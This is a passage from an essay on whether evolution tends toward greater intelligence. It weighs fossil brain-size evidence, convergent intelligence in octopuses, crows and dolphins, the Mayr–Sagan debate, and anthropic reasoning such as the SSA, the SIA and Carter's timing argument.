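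### What the test could miss

Every living mammal species has had the same amount of time to evolve since the first mammal. If a weak push toward larger brains had acted on all of them equally and at a constant rate, their totals in the third step would be similar, leaving nothing to compare in the fourth. The test detects trends that show up in fast-changing lineages but could miss a slow, uniform one, so fossils are still needed.

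The fossils appear to favour the Marsh–Lartet rule. Most of the mammals older than 30 million years in Jerison and colleagues' collection have EQs below 0.5, while many living ones are around 1. The horses in the table follow this pattern. The researchers also measured how much of the brain's surface is neocortex, the layered outer part that is greatly enlarged in primates. They estimate that its average share rose by about five percentage points every ten million years. They give two versions of the overall rise, from about 20 to 50 percent and from 15 to 58 percent, so its size is uncertain.

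But many of the small-brained fossils belong to groups that later died out, and losing them would raise the average even if brains in the surviving groups had not changed. Jerison and colleagues warn that their traditional methods ignore how species are related. They chose these methods so that readers could compare the results with Jerison's earlier work, since he died while the paper was in review. The EQs also use the straight line, which fits large animals poorly.

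The starting date also matters. Their mammal data begin about 60 million years ago, soon after the asteroid impact that ended the age of dinosaurs. Jerison and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bertrand and colleagues, who found that relative brain size in placental mammals was lower after the extinction than before it, because bodies grew first and brains caught up later. Part of the subsequent rise was therefore a recovery, and measuring from that low point makes the long-term increase look larger than it was.

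Bertrand's result is also evidence against Drake's idea that catastrophes speed up the growth of intelligence. After the best-known mass extinction, the mammals that flourished at first were the ones that got big. Drake could say that their brains still grew in absolute terms, but larger bodies would have brought larger brains anyway.

Many mammals may still have been under slow pressure toward larger brains, but that would be a fact only about mammals, and other vertebrates have had far longer to respond to any such pressure. Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, note that a typical bird or mammal has a brain about ten times as large as that of a cold-blooded vertebrate of the same size. Amphibians and most groups of fish have stayed small-brained. Sharks and rays are an ancient group, but their relative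 brain size is similar to that of birds whose chicks can feed themselves soon after hatching. So relative brain size doesn't consistently increase from older classes to newer ones.

### What large brains cost

Song and colleagues think the differences come mainly from how much energy animals can supply to their brains. Brains need a lot of energy all the time, so an animal that would benefit from a larger brain may still be unable to fuel it. Biologists call this idea the expensive brain hypothesis.

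The brain's energy needs are hardest to meet early in life. Young animals usually need to grow quickly, because small animals are easy to eat, and a growing brain competes with the rest of the body for food. Parents can ease the problem by producing larger newborns. If this is right, species with larger newborns should also have larger brains for their adult body size.

The researchers tested the prediction on 2,580 species and found the expected link in mammals, birds, and sharks and their relatives. They didn't find it in lampreys, amphibians or most bony fish taken as whole classes. In every cold-blooded class they could test, species that abandon their eggs showed no link. The link appeared only where parents guard the eggs, carry them or feed the embryos.

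Temperature is the other condition. When a cold-blooded animal cools down, its body uses much less energy but its brain uses only a little less, so the brain's share of the total rises. Cold brains also work less well. In a separate sample of 1,059 vertebrates, Song and colleagues found that warmer species had larger brains, and that species with both warm bodies and large newborns had larger brains than the sum of the two separate effects would predict. For fish, they had to use water temperature as a proxy for body temperature, which probably made sharks look colder than they are.

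These are correlations, and a larger brain might also help parents look after their young. Still, the costs plausibly explain why brains stayed small in so many lineages. Even birds and mammals with very simple diets and social lives have larger brains for their size than fish with complicated ones, so the need for cleverness can't by itself explain the pattern.

All this is compatible with selection pushing every animal towards intelligence, as long as drawbacks can hold that push back. This version of a general drive is hard to refute, but it is much less useful, because every trait that helps an animal in some way has a "drive" in this sense, including armour, speed and enormous horns. How a lineage evolves depends on whether a trait's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and for most animals a larger brain apparently hasn't been worth the extra food. Bats are warm-blooded and feed their young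 on milk, so they meet both conditions, but they show no trend towards larger brains.

Large brains may also make a species more vulnerable to extinction. Big-brained animals tend to mature late and have few young, so their numbers recover slowly after a famine or an epidemic. In *The ten-million-year explosion*, Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2023) estimated the cognitive abilities of living and extinct primates and found that the more able species tended to survive for less time. Lineages with greater ability also split into new species more often, which would partly offset those losses. The team inferred the abilities of extinct primates from the size of their braincases, so the result is about brain size.

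### The human line, up and recently down

About two million years ago, the average braincase of early members of our genus held roughly 750 millilitres. By 30,000 years ago, the average had nearly doubled. Brains in hominins, the group made up of humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees, might have grown gradually during each species' existence, or stayed the same size within each species and jumped when a new one appeared.

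Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, studied 285 fossil skulls covering about seven million years. They tested whether later species had larger brains than their body size would predict, and whether later members of the same species did. To separate these two trends, they split each skull's age into the average age of its species and the skull's difference from that average.

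One study of hominins found that brain size grew within species, with no separate trend between species. Growth was slow in *Australopithecus africanus*, an early species, much faster in later ones such as *Homo sapiens*, and fastest in Neanderthals.

The main weakness is the body-size data. Of the 285 skulls, 184 had no body mass recorded for that individual, so the researchers assigned each a random value from the range known for its species, also matching by period and region where they had enough fossils. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times, varying uncertain dates and species names, and tried other ways of filling the gaps. The main result held, but repeating the procedure can't recover the missing body masses.

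Brain growth within species suggests that selection favoured larger brains among members of the same population. Drake's mechanism, in which disasters remove the less intelligent species, would more naturally produce a trend between species. Püschel and colleagues also reject one constant pressure on all hominins, because the rate of growth differed so much between species. They suggest that brains and culture, or brains and language, may have reinforced each other. Hominin brain growth is a real case of the acceleration that Kurzweil and Erden describe, but it happened in one small group of animals, and the suggested explanation depends on circumstances that most animals never face.

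That series of skulls ends with the last ice age. *Selection for smaller brains in Holocene human evolution* (Hawks, 2011) found that human brains have shrunk since then. Over the past 10,000 years, the average braincase shrank by 100 to 150 millilitres in Europe, China, southern Africa and Australia. During the previous 800,000 years it had grown by about 70 millilitres every 100,000 years, so the decline was roughly 14 to 21 times as fast as the growth.

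Smaller bodies explain only a little of the shrinkage of the human braincase. By Hawks's estimate, selection that made people one kilogram lighter would reduce the braincase by 4.3 millilitres. People became at most about five kilograms lighter, which accounts for about 22 millilitres. A loss of 150 millilitres would require them to have become about 35 kilograms lighter. In Europe, average height stayed roughly the same for the last 4,000 to 6,000 years while the braincase shrank by about 100 millilitres.

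Hawks considers chance a very unlikely explanation in such large populations and concludes that selection favoured smaller brains, or something closely tied to them. Early farmers often ate poorly, so a brain that used less energy might have helped them if it worked as well as a larger one. Dogs, cattle and sheep also have smaller brains than their wild relatives. He doesn't claim to know the cause, and the evidence is uneven. The early sample from southern Africa had only 12 skulls, a series from ancient Nubia showed no clear decline, and researchers in different regions measured skulls in different ways.

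If he is right, the decline is a reason not to extrapolate even a driven trend. McShea had said that it would be reasonable to expect humans to get cleverer if the trend in primates was driven. The evidence now suggests that it was driven for tens of millions of years, but on his account the brains of our own species have recently shrunk. People invented farming, cities, writing and science during that period, so humanity became much more capable without further brain growth.

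### Whether a bigger brain means a cleverer animal

Changes in brain size would matter less if brain size had little to do with ability. *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size* describes the link as controversial but supported by studies of several mammals and birds, where species with larger brains for their body size show more complex behaviour. This evidence makes brain size worth measuring, but it isn't enough to rank particular species by ability.

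In the table of EQs, the monk saki ranks above the chimpanzee, although its brain is about a ninth of the size. According to a summary by Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues, Deaner and colleagues compared laboratory tests on primates and found that great apes did better than the other primates. Deaner and colleagues later found that absolute brain size predicts performance in non-human primates better than brain size corrected for body size. A small monkey may have a high EQ mostly because its body is light.

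If absolute brain size is what counts, the rise in brain size might be much more widespread than tests of relative size suggest. Brains usually grow as bodies do, and Alroy found that North American fossil mammals tended to evolve larger bodies. But absolute size can't be all that counts outside primates, since a sperm whale's brain is more than five times the size of a person's. Much of the extra brain tissue in a large animal may simply serve its larger body. Nobody has yet found a measure that works equally well for whales, bats and apes.

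In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking rather than a single scale, and he thinks the search for an evolutionary trend is misguided. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and says there is no scientific evidence for any such order. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless idea.

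Studies of primates suggest that he overstates the case. Reader and colleagues searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of five behaviours in 62 primate species: deceiving others, getting at hidden food, inventing new behaviour, using tools and learning from others. Species that did a lot of one tended to do a lot of the rest, which would not be expected if the abilities were unrelated. According to Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues, a single underlying factor accounted for 65 percent of the variation. Deaner and colleagues found that their laboratory tests ranked one group of primates above another consistently in more than 80 percent of comparisons.

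The two kinds of evidence agree only moderately, with a correlation of 0.48. The common factor leaves 35 percent of the variation unexplained, and researchers dispute what it means. More importantly, primates are close relatives with similar hands, eyes and ways of life, and the five behaviours are things that people do well. They don't include skills such as remembering where acorns are stored. So a rough ordering of lemurs, monkeys and apes is defensible, but it gives no way to place an octopus or a parrot among them.

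Kelly's conclusion about machines doesn't follow even if he is right about animals. An athlete who beat everyone else in all ten events of a decathlon would be the best however the judges weighted the events. Similarly, a system that exceeded the best people in almost every cognitive task would be superintelligent even without a single scale of intelligence. Kelly doubts that one system could do this because he thinks designs always involve trade-offs, but that is a claim about engineering and doesn't make the idea of superintelligence meaningless.

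His objection is stronger against the claim that intelligence has risen over the history of life. Most lineages have probably gained some abilities and lost others, so whether intelligence rose overall depends on how much weight each ability gets. Even in our own ancestors, whose brains grew, the parts devoted to smell became unusually small.

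## Whether high intelligence evolved repeatedly

If evolution reaches high intelligence easily, it should have done so in many lineages with different starting points. Mayr and Sagan (1996) argued over whether it had in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*, which first appeared in 1995 in a newsletter about the search for life on other planets. The answer mattered to both men because it affects the odds that extraterrestrials are sending radio signals.

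Sagan, the astronomer, saw an overall trend towards intelligence in the fossil record, though he accepted that evolution plans nothing. He wrote that "other things being equal, it is better to be smart than to be stupid". Mayr, the biologist, answered that life on Earth refutes this. Bacteria, fungi and plants never became smart. He found intelligence in only one of more than 28 phyla, the main divisions of the animal kingdom. This was the chordates, which include all animals with backbones. He considered the cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) a doubtful second case. He guessed that as many as 50 billion species had existed, of which only one had the intelligence to found a civilisation.

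Sagan replied that bacteria did become smart, since we descend from them. As Lineweaver points out, Mayr meant the bacteria that split off from our line, which have gone on evolving for about three billion years without producing high intelligence. Mayr is right about those, but his examples don't quite refute Sagan's sentence, which applies only when other things are equal. For a mushroom they aren't, because it can't chase or flee, so a brain would use up food and do it little good. But once we allow for such drawbacks, we can no longer use Sagan's sentence to predict which lineages will get smarter.

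Sagan had a better reply to the figure of 50 billion. If one planet is enough to extrapolate from, he said, a planet full of species produces a technological one well before its star dies. Otherwise, Mayr's odds are unfounded too. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose each species has a one in 50 billion chance of founding a civilisation, independently of the others. Planets that produce 50 billion species would then average one civilisation each, and about 63 percent would get at least one. Civilisations could therefore be common among planets with life even if very few species ever found one.

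### Contingency and convergence

Mayr was extending an argument that the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson had made in a 1964 article, "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids". Simpson argued that each species depends on a long chain of earlier events that could easily have gone differently. He concluded that with a different causal chain, "Homo sapiens would not exist" (quoted in Vakoch 2013, *Life Beyond Earth and the Evolutionary Synthesis*). The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky later added that even a planet stocked with every creature alive in the Eocene, the epoch that ended about 34 million years ago, would need the same mutations and the same selection on tens of thousands of genes to produce humans again.

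These arguments show that humans in particular would not evolve twice, but Sagan was asking about anything that could build a radio telescope, whatever its shape or chemistry. Any particular five-card poker hand has about a one in 2.6 million chance of being dealt, but about 42 percent of hands contain exactly one pair. Similarly, Simpson's reasoning shows that our evolution was improbable but leaves open how many other evolutionary outcomes would have met Sagan's criterion. The geneticist H. J. Muller shared Simpson's and Dobzhansky's emphasis on accident but still thought intelligence was a natural product of evolution. Vakoch suggests that Sagan, who worked with Muller as a student, may have influenced him.

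The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks evolution repeatedly finds the same solutions. His chapter *The non-prevalence of humanoids* (2003), in a book subtitled *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*, attributes the common belief that aliens would be nothing like us largely to Simpson. Conway Morris disagrees with that belief because of convergence, the separate evolution of similar traits in different lineages. For example, octopuses and humans both have camera-like eyes, although their last common ancestor did not. A University of Cambridge article on his later book *The Runes of Evolution* reports his explanation, that the number of possible designs is more than astronomical but only a minute fraction of them work. He concludes that intelligent life will emerge in any habitable zone "that doesn't boil or freeze".

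Some designs that look workable have never appeared. Why Evolution Is True's *Does evolutionary convergence prove God* (2011), a blog post answering a similar argument, gives the example of snakes that eat grass. Snakes have existed for about 125 million years and grass is plentiful, but no snake has evolved to eat it. If we deny that there is an opening for grass-eating snakes just because evolution hasn't filled it, the claim that evolution fills every opening becomes true by definition and predicts nothing.

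A catalogue of convergences also leaves out failures, so it can't give a success rate. The two sides count different things, so both counts could be correct. Mayr counted only minds like ours, so he thought intelligence had evolved once, compared with at least 40 times for eyes. Conway Morris counts the playfulness of octopuses and some birds as a sign that human-like intelligence is convergent.

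### What the animals can do

*Children of time* (Mussini, 2023) reviews the evidence on the most intelligent animals. The table lists one ability for each of five of these animals, ordered by how long ago their ancestors separated from ours.

| Animal | Last ancestor shared with humans | One documented ability |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus | About 600 million years ago | One species carries a portable shelter around and sets it up later |
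| New Caledonian crow | About 310 million years ago | Makes hooked probes from twigs and leaves to get at food |
| Elephant | 66 to 100 million years ago | Breaks off branches to make fly swats |
| Dolphin | About 85 million years ago | Picks up ways of using tools from companions |
| Chimpanzee | 5 to 10 million years ago | Makes tools in advance for future use |

Abilities like these are convergent only if the shared ancestor lacked them. That ancestor lived 85 million years ago and can't be tested, so Mussini relies on fossil braincases. The last common ancestor of whales and hippos had an EQ of about 0.47, less than half the average for living mammals, and the EQ of the first fully aquatic whales was barely higher. Whale brains grew sharply about 35 million years ago, and brains in the group that includes dolphins grew again 15 to 20 million years ago. An early relative of elephants had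 an EQ of about 0.2, and sustained growth began only about 30 million years ago. So the large brains of dolphins, elephants and apes arose separately, even though whales as a whole show no steady trend.

Mussini concludes that social, tool-using intelligence evolved at least eight times within roughly the last 100 million years. The eight groups are cephalopods without external shells, parrots, crows and their relatives, elephants, whales, apes, Old World monkeys and New World monkeys. Three of these are primates, so the list is less varied than the number eight suggests. Cephalopods also fit the "social" description poorly, since most octopuses live alone. But counting the primates as one case and excluding the cephalopods still leaves five cases, which is hard to reconcile with Mayr's view that high intelligence evolved only once.

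### Different routes to a large brain

For decades, the leading explanation for large brains was the social brain hypothesis, which holds that animals need them to keep track of allies, rivals and mates in a group. The hypothesis doesn't easily explain the large brains of octopuses, because many cephalopods breed once and die, few look after their young, and some eat each other.

Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, searched 3,933 papers for data on the 79 cephalopod species with comparable brain measurements. Before analyzing the data, they registered predictions from a mathematical model of how brains evolve. In the model, a bigger brain uses more energy but stores more useful knowledge, which an animal can get from others or by its own trial and error. For animals that learn alone, the model predicts larger brains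 where there is a lot of food for those that work out how to get it, and no effect of group living on brain size.

The data fitted the prediction: allowing for body size and how closely the species are related, those living on or near the seafloor had brains about 0.58 standard deviations larger than those living in open water (plausible range 0.08 to 1.07). Species found in shallower water also tended to have larger brains. Group-living species had slightly smaller brains, by 0.26 standard deviations, but the plausible range for the difference was −0.60 to 0.17, so the true effect could be zero. The results were much the same for squid and cuttlefish alone, which matters because none of the octopuses in the sample lived in groups.

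Basava and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the seafloor caused the larger brains, and other theories predict the same pattern. The contrast with vertebrates isn't clear-cut either. Among whales, species with mid-sized groups have the largest brains, but one study of primates found that eating fruit predicted brain size better than group size did. Still, cephalopods show that a lineage can evolve a large brain without much of a social life. Mussini reaches a similar view, noting that of the causes people usually propose for mammals and birds, only a complex and changeable environment also applies to cephalopods.

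This supports Sagan's argument that many separate routes to intelligence could add up to a fair chance even if each was unlikely. It gives less support to the inherent-drive claim, because if particular local conditions enlarged brains in each group, no general drive is needed to explain the increase.

### Whether these were separate trials

Lineweaver doubts that we can learn much from any of these animals about what evolution would do elsewhere, because they all share some 3.5 billion years of ancestry with us. He gives the example of eyes, which evolved "independently" in lineages that had been separate for about 500 million of the four billion years of life's history, or about 12 percent. For the rest of that time the lineages had the same ancestors, from which they inherited the same light-sensitive proteins and the same genes for shaping a head.

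Lineweaver thinks the same goes for brains. The last common ancestor of dolphins and humans already had a head, a small brain and a set of genes that could adjust the brain's growth, which he compares to toggle switches. If thousands of species have the same limited set of switches and face varied challenges, some of them will flip the same ones. Large brains in dolphins and humans would then be evidence of what is easy to change in a mammal, not of a universal pressure that also acts on life with a different history.

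This objection is strong for mammals. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that the types of nerve cell in the neocortex, their electrical behaviour and the circuits they form are remarkably similar in marsupial and placental mammals. Dolphin and primate brains differ a good deal in their fine structure, but elephants, dolphins and apes all inherited the same basic kind of neocortex and enlarged it.

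The octopus is a much better test because very little of the machinery for complex learning existed when its lineage split from ours. Our last common ancestor had a very simple nervous system and, according to Mussini, plausibly no brain. By Lineweaver's measure, the two lineages have been separate for only about 15 percent of life's history, hardly more than in his example of eyes. That low figure mostly reflects a poor measure, since nearly all of the shared time passed before any creature had a nerve cell.

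The objection still partly holds, because octopuses and humans both inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor. Octopus intelligence therefore isn't evidence of how likely nerve cells were to evolve. Lineweaver observes that heads seem to have evolved only once. So the octopus supports a claim about what can happen once animals have nerves, and extending that claim to a planet with only microbes requires a separate argument.

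Lineweaver doesn't mention that shared ancestry also weakens the case against Sagan. If dolphins and humans don't count as independent successes because they share ancestors, then the hundreds of thousands of beetle species don't count as independent failures either. Beetles share a small body and a hard outer skeleton, and whatever keeps one species from evolving a large brain probably keeps the others from it too. Mayr's "millions" of lineages that never became intelligent therefore amount to far fewer independent trials.

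Lineweaver himself uses the octopus to argue that a big brain doesn't lead to technology. He says octopuses have evolved separately from us for 600 million years and don't seem close to building a radio telescope. Mussini answers that this confuses the age of the lineage with the age of its intelligence. The nautilus, a relative that kept its shell, has a simple ring of nerve tissue for a brain, and early cephalopods probably did too. Elaborate brains evolved after some lineages had lost their shells and had to cope with increasingly varied fish. Intelligent octopuses are therefore fairly recent, and have had much less time to develop technology than Lineweaver assumes.

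### Why human-level intelligence appeared once

Crows and chimpanzees make tools, but their tools improve little from one generation to the next, whereas people keep each improvement and add to it. Mussini treats this cumulative culture as what separates us from other clever animals. New Caledonian crows show at most a trace of it, in regional tool designs that look like modifications of an older one.

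Mayr thought high intelligence was rare either because selection doesn't favour it or because it is extraordinarily hard to acquire. In support of the second explanation, he cited a suggestion that our ancestors had to stop living in trees before their brains could grow, because mothers needed their arms free to carry helpless babies. The model behind the cephalopod study also supports the second explanation. Under most settings, it produces animals that learn mainly by themselves. Only a narrow range of settings leads to a runaway reliance on culture, and that range requires accurate copying and a variety of individuals to learn from. No one knows how narrow the range is in nature.

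Mussini objects that our ancestors made the last step too quickly for it to have been very hard. They separated from the ancestors of chimpanzees less than ten million years ago, whereas hundreds of millions of years passed between earlier transitions such as the origin of complex cells and the origin of animals. This objection is weaker than it looks, because we can learn how long the step takes from the one lineage that completed it, but we can learn little about how many lineages ever began it.

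Mussini's own explanation is that clever animals are recent and one of them had to be first. Earlier fossils include no good candidates. Troodontids had the largest brains of any dinosaurs relative to body size, but they were about level with ostriches and chickens. *Kawingasaurus*, a burrowing relative of early mammals that lived about 255 million years ago, had an EQ of 0.52, which was exceptional for its time. Mussini thinks living apes, monkeys, dolphins, crows and parrots could in principle follow us within about ten million years, if the human lineage is any guide.

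This explanation is based on a passive trend in which each lineage follows a random walk, as described earlier, but the number of lineages grows exponentially. The highest of N lineages is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the start, and the standard deviation grows with √t. If N grows as e^(rt), then √(2 ln N) equals √(2rt), so the maximum grows in proportion to t instead of slowing down as it would with a fixed number of lineages. If each step multiplies relative brain size instead of adding to it, the maximum rises exponentially.

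Mussini compares this with a 1983 curve in which the highest EQ among animals doubles about every 51 million years. The fit isn't strong evidence. The curve uses living species such as the lamprey to represent early animals, and its last points are three human species, so it has the fault Lineweaver found in Jerison's plot. Palaeontologists also disagree about whether the number of species has grown exponentially or levelled off. Still, it is striking that one of the most optimistic recent arguments about the evolution of intelligence assumes no push towards it.

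Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, point out that a trait can be unique without being improbable if the first organisms to have it take over the available space and shut out the rest. They suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives before humans "pulled up the ladder" by driving the others to extinction. Neanderthals are the obvious candidates because they controlled fire, wore ornaments and made tools from several parts, although researchers still disagree about whether our ancestors caused their disappearance. Sagan made the same point about societies, using the example of the Aztecs, whose civilisation Europeans destroyed before anyone could find out whether they would have built a radio telescope.

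Blocking by humans can explain why there is no second species like us now, but not why there was none 50 million years ago, before humans existed. Neanderthals were such close relatives of ours that even a Neanderthal civilisation would have been weak evidence of convergence.

Others suspect an unusual kind of selection. In *The Mating Mind* (2000), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that people's ancestors chose partners partly for wit, language and creativity, much as peahens choose males with showy tails. Because offspring inherit both the trait and the preference for it, the two can reinforce each other until the trait grows well beyond what survival requires. That would explain why the human mind seems more capable than gathering food on a savannah required. It would also explain why such minds are rare, since animals that choose mates by display have mostly evolved bright feathers,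 songs or antlers. But the theory has to explain why our ancestors came to prefer cleverness, and fossils preserve very little evidence of courtship. Competition for mates also doesn't reliably enlarge brains. Basava and colleagues mention a study of bats in which species with promiscuous females had smaller brains than those with monogamous ones.

These explanations can be combined, but they imply different outcomes if humans vanished. If we were simply the first, or were blocking other species, a lineage of crows or monkeys would have a reasonable chance of evolving intelligence like ours in the next few tens of millions of years. If the last step is hard, or depended on an unusual preference in mates, the planet would probably still have many clever animals, but none able to build things like telescopes.

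### From clever animals to human-level minds

The octopus is the most informative case because it shows that complex learning is not peculiar to animals with backbones. Flexible problem-solving evolved from a very simple nervous system at least twice. This supports the view that intelligence is not a fluke, and would do so even if all the mammals and birds on the list counted as a single case.

The repeated evolution of large brains supports the conclusion that high intelligence is possible for several kinds of body and sometimes advantageous, but it does not show that evolution pushes all animals toward it. Flight also evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, yet hardly anyone concludes that evolution pushes all animals toward flight. Most animal lineages never evolved flight, and the ancestors of ostriches and penguins could fly but lost the ability.

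Convergence offers even less support for the step from clever animals to minds like ours. Our own lineage doesn't count, since we couldn't have observed it failing. That leaves seven of Mussini's eight groups, and none of them has produced a human-level mind. Even if each had had a 35 percent chance of doing so by now, all seven would have failed about one time in 20. If the chance had been one in a million, all seven would almost certainly have failed, so we can't tell from their failure which figure is closer to the truth.

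## What our own existence hides about the odds

Every step from the first cells to human beings succeeded at least once, but this doesn't show that evolution tends to succeed, because we would have found the same record even if success were extraordinarily rare. Any civilisation that evolves will look back on a planet that produced intelligence, whether that happens on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because the other planets have no one to observe the failure.

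This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because observers can only observe from places that produced observers. If you collected the altimeter records of everyone standing on the summit of Everest, each would show a long climb with a few dips. The records would look much the same whether nine climbers in ten reach the top or one in a thousand, so although they describe the route well, you couldn't use them to work out how many people turned back.

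The same bias applies to each stage in the evolution of minds like ours. If such minds require nerve cells, all beings who have them will find nerve cells in their ancestry, however unlikely nerve cells were to evolve. The growth of brains along the human line and the human ancestors on Kurzweil's chart are therefore very weak evidence of a general tendency.

Some evidence is not affected by the bias. We could exist even if crows had never become clever, or if humans had appeared later in the roughly billion years that Earth has left as a habitable planet. Philosophers disagree about how to use such facts, and about whether our existence is itself evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

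### Ten rooms or a thousand

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or 1,000 people if it lands tails. Each person wakes alone in a numbered room. You know all this, and you discover that your room number is between 1 and 10. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all actual observers of your kind. Before you see your number, the probability of heads stays at 1/2 under this rule, because you would be in some room either way. If the coin landed heads, there are ten people and you are certain to have a number up to 10. If it landed tails, there are 1,000 people and the chance is 1 in 100. Seeing a number in that range is therefore 100 times as likely under heads, which raises the probability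 of heads to 100/101, or about 99 percent.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the rule that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom combine it with SSA. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you see your number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Your low number then favours heads by the same factor, so the two cancel and the probability of heads is 1/2.

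| Probability of heads | Before you see your number | After you see it is between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Each answer has something in its favour. If God repeated the experiment many times, half the people in low-numbered rooms would be in runs where the coin landed heads, as SIA predicts. But under SIA, you should also be 99 percent sure that a fair coin landed tails before you have looked at anything, merely because you exist.

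### What the two rules imply about intelligence

To use SSA, you have to choose a reference class, the group from which you imagine yourself drawn. If it contains all evolved intelligent beings, every member will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether intelligence evolves easily or not. Finding that it evolved on ours is therefore not evidence either way.

Facts about other branches of the tree of life are more useful. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which didn't have to evolve for humans to exist. Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 percent or on 100 percent of planets like ours. Since Earth has it, you should now think the 100 percent figure is 100 times as likely as the 1 percent figure. Intelligence in octopuses and crows is evidence for the same reason. Humans could exist only if their ancestors developed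 complex learning, however difficult that was, but they didn't need octopuses to develop it.

This evidence still leaves several possibilities open. In a set of slides on the subject, Shulman lists three:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from a worm-like ancestor.
- Clever animals evolve easily, but a very unlikely step separates them from humans.
- The worm-like ancestor happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, and we wouldn't be here if it hadn't.

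Shulman and Bostrom add that an octopus brain might work in a way that can't be scaled up to human level, just as the methods of a chess program don't extend to most other tasks. So under SSA, convergence makes it less likely that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, but it can't rule that out.

SIA gives a much stronger answer. If you began by thinking easy and hard evolution equally likely, you should consider easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, because it would produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many beings in your position. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

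SIA favours worlds where intelligence evolves fairly often and fairly late, rather than worlds where it evolves as easily as possible. Our planet took about 4.5 billion years to produce a civilisation. If intelligence usually evolved within a few hundred million years, there would be more civilisations but fewer with a history like ours. SIA also favours worlds where something keeps civilisations from spreading or being noticed, because we see no aliens and a galaxy full of expanding civilisations might have left no room for us.

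### Objections to SIA and a proposed alternative

Critics object that SIA lets people conclude too much without investigating anything. If you give any chance to a universe with infinitely many people like you, SIA makes you certain that you live in one. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) gives a stranger example, a theory that each planet has an enormous number of copies of itself on "other planes". The theory sounds absurd, but SIA favours it so heavily that a believer in SIA would struggle to reject it. Philosophers call this the "presumptuous philosopher" problem.

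Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, try to avoid the problem while still counting our existence as evidence. They imagine a woman, Alice, who has spent her whole life in a prison cell. If she asks only how likely it is that someone with her exact memories would exist, she will favor more populated universes, because they have more chances to produce such a person. If she began with no idea, even roughly, of how often life starts on suitable planets, she would become 99.9 percent sure, without leaving her cell, that it starts on more than one in 1,000 of them.

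Brewer and colleagues think Alice should also ask how likely it is that she, out of everyone who exists, would be the one doing the reasoning. More observers give her more chances to exist but make her a smaller share of the total, and the two effects cancel. What remains is the probability that anyone exists at all:

L = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Here p is the chance that a suitable planet produces observers, and N is the number of suitable planets. L is close to 1 whenever p is much larger than 1/N, so Alice's existence is evidence against smaller values of p but gives almost no evidence about which larger value is right.

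Under the formula, what we can infer about the odds from our existence depends on the size of the universe. If there were only 10²⁴ suitable planets, each with a one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, the probability that anyone would exist would be about one in 10⁹⁷⁶, so our existence would practically rule out those odds. In an infinite universe, somebody would exist even at those odds, so we could infer nothing about them from our existence. Odds of one in 10²⁰ would be compatible with our existence in either case, though they would leave nearly every galaxy without intelligent life.

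This approach still requires a reference class. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class doesn't change the substantive conclusions as long as it is large enough for the question. They give intuitive arguments for this and leave the formal theory for later work.

*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) raises another objection by defending Whitmire's argument that it is a mistake to give life on Earth a probability of 1 just because we know it exists. Whitmire says we should instead ask how likely life on Earth was before it happened. This is a fair point about evidence we already have, but the answer depends on how we describe that evidence. "This particular planet produced life" is much likelier if life starts easily, while "Some planet produced life, and its inhabitants are asking about it" may be nearly certain whether or not it does. The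 second description seems better because we didn't pick Earth before knowing that it had life.

### Carter's coincidence

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the timing of our arrival suggests intelligent life is very rare. Evolution took about four billion years to produce a civilisation on Earth, and in roughly another billion the brightening sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for complex life. Evolution therefore used most of the available time.

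Carter saw no reason to expect such a close match, since biology sets the pace of evolution and nuclear physics sets the lifetime of the sun. He considered three possibilities for how long intelligence typically takes to evolve:

- **Much less time than a planet has.** Civilisations would usually appear early, and we should have found ourselves on a much younger Earth.
- **About as much time as a planet has.** Two unrelated processes would happen to take about equally long.
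- **Much more time than a planet has.** Most planets would never produce a civilisation. The few that did would have to finish before time ran out, and would often finish late.

Carter thought the last was the most plausible. He rejected a close match in advance because unrelated timescales can differ by many orders of magnitude. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) tests that assumption on other quantities, including the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive isotopes. Only 38 of them, or 1.3 percent, are between a tenth of a year and ten years. Across three such examples, the average rate of near-matches was 2.6 percent. Isotopes are a loose guide to evolution, but the results support Carter's view that close matches between unrelated timescales are unusual. They don't test whether evolution and the planet's history are unrelated.

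### Picking locks against the clock

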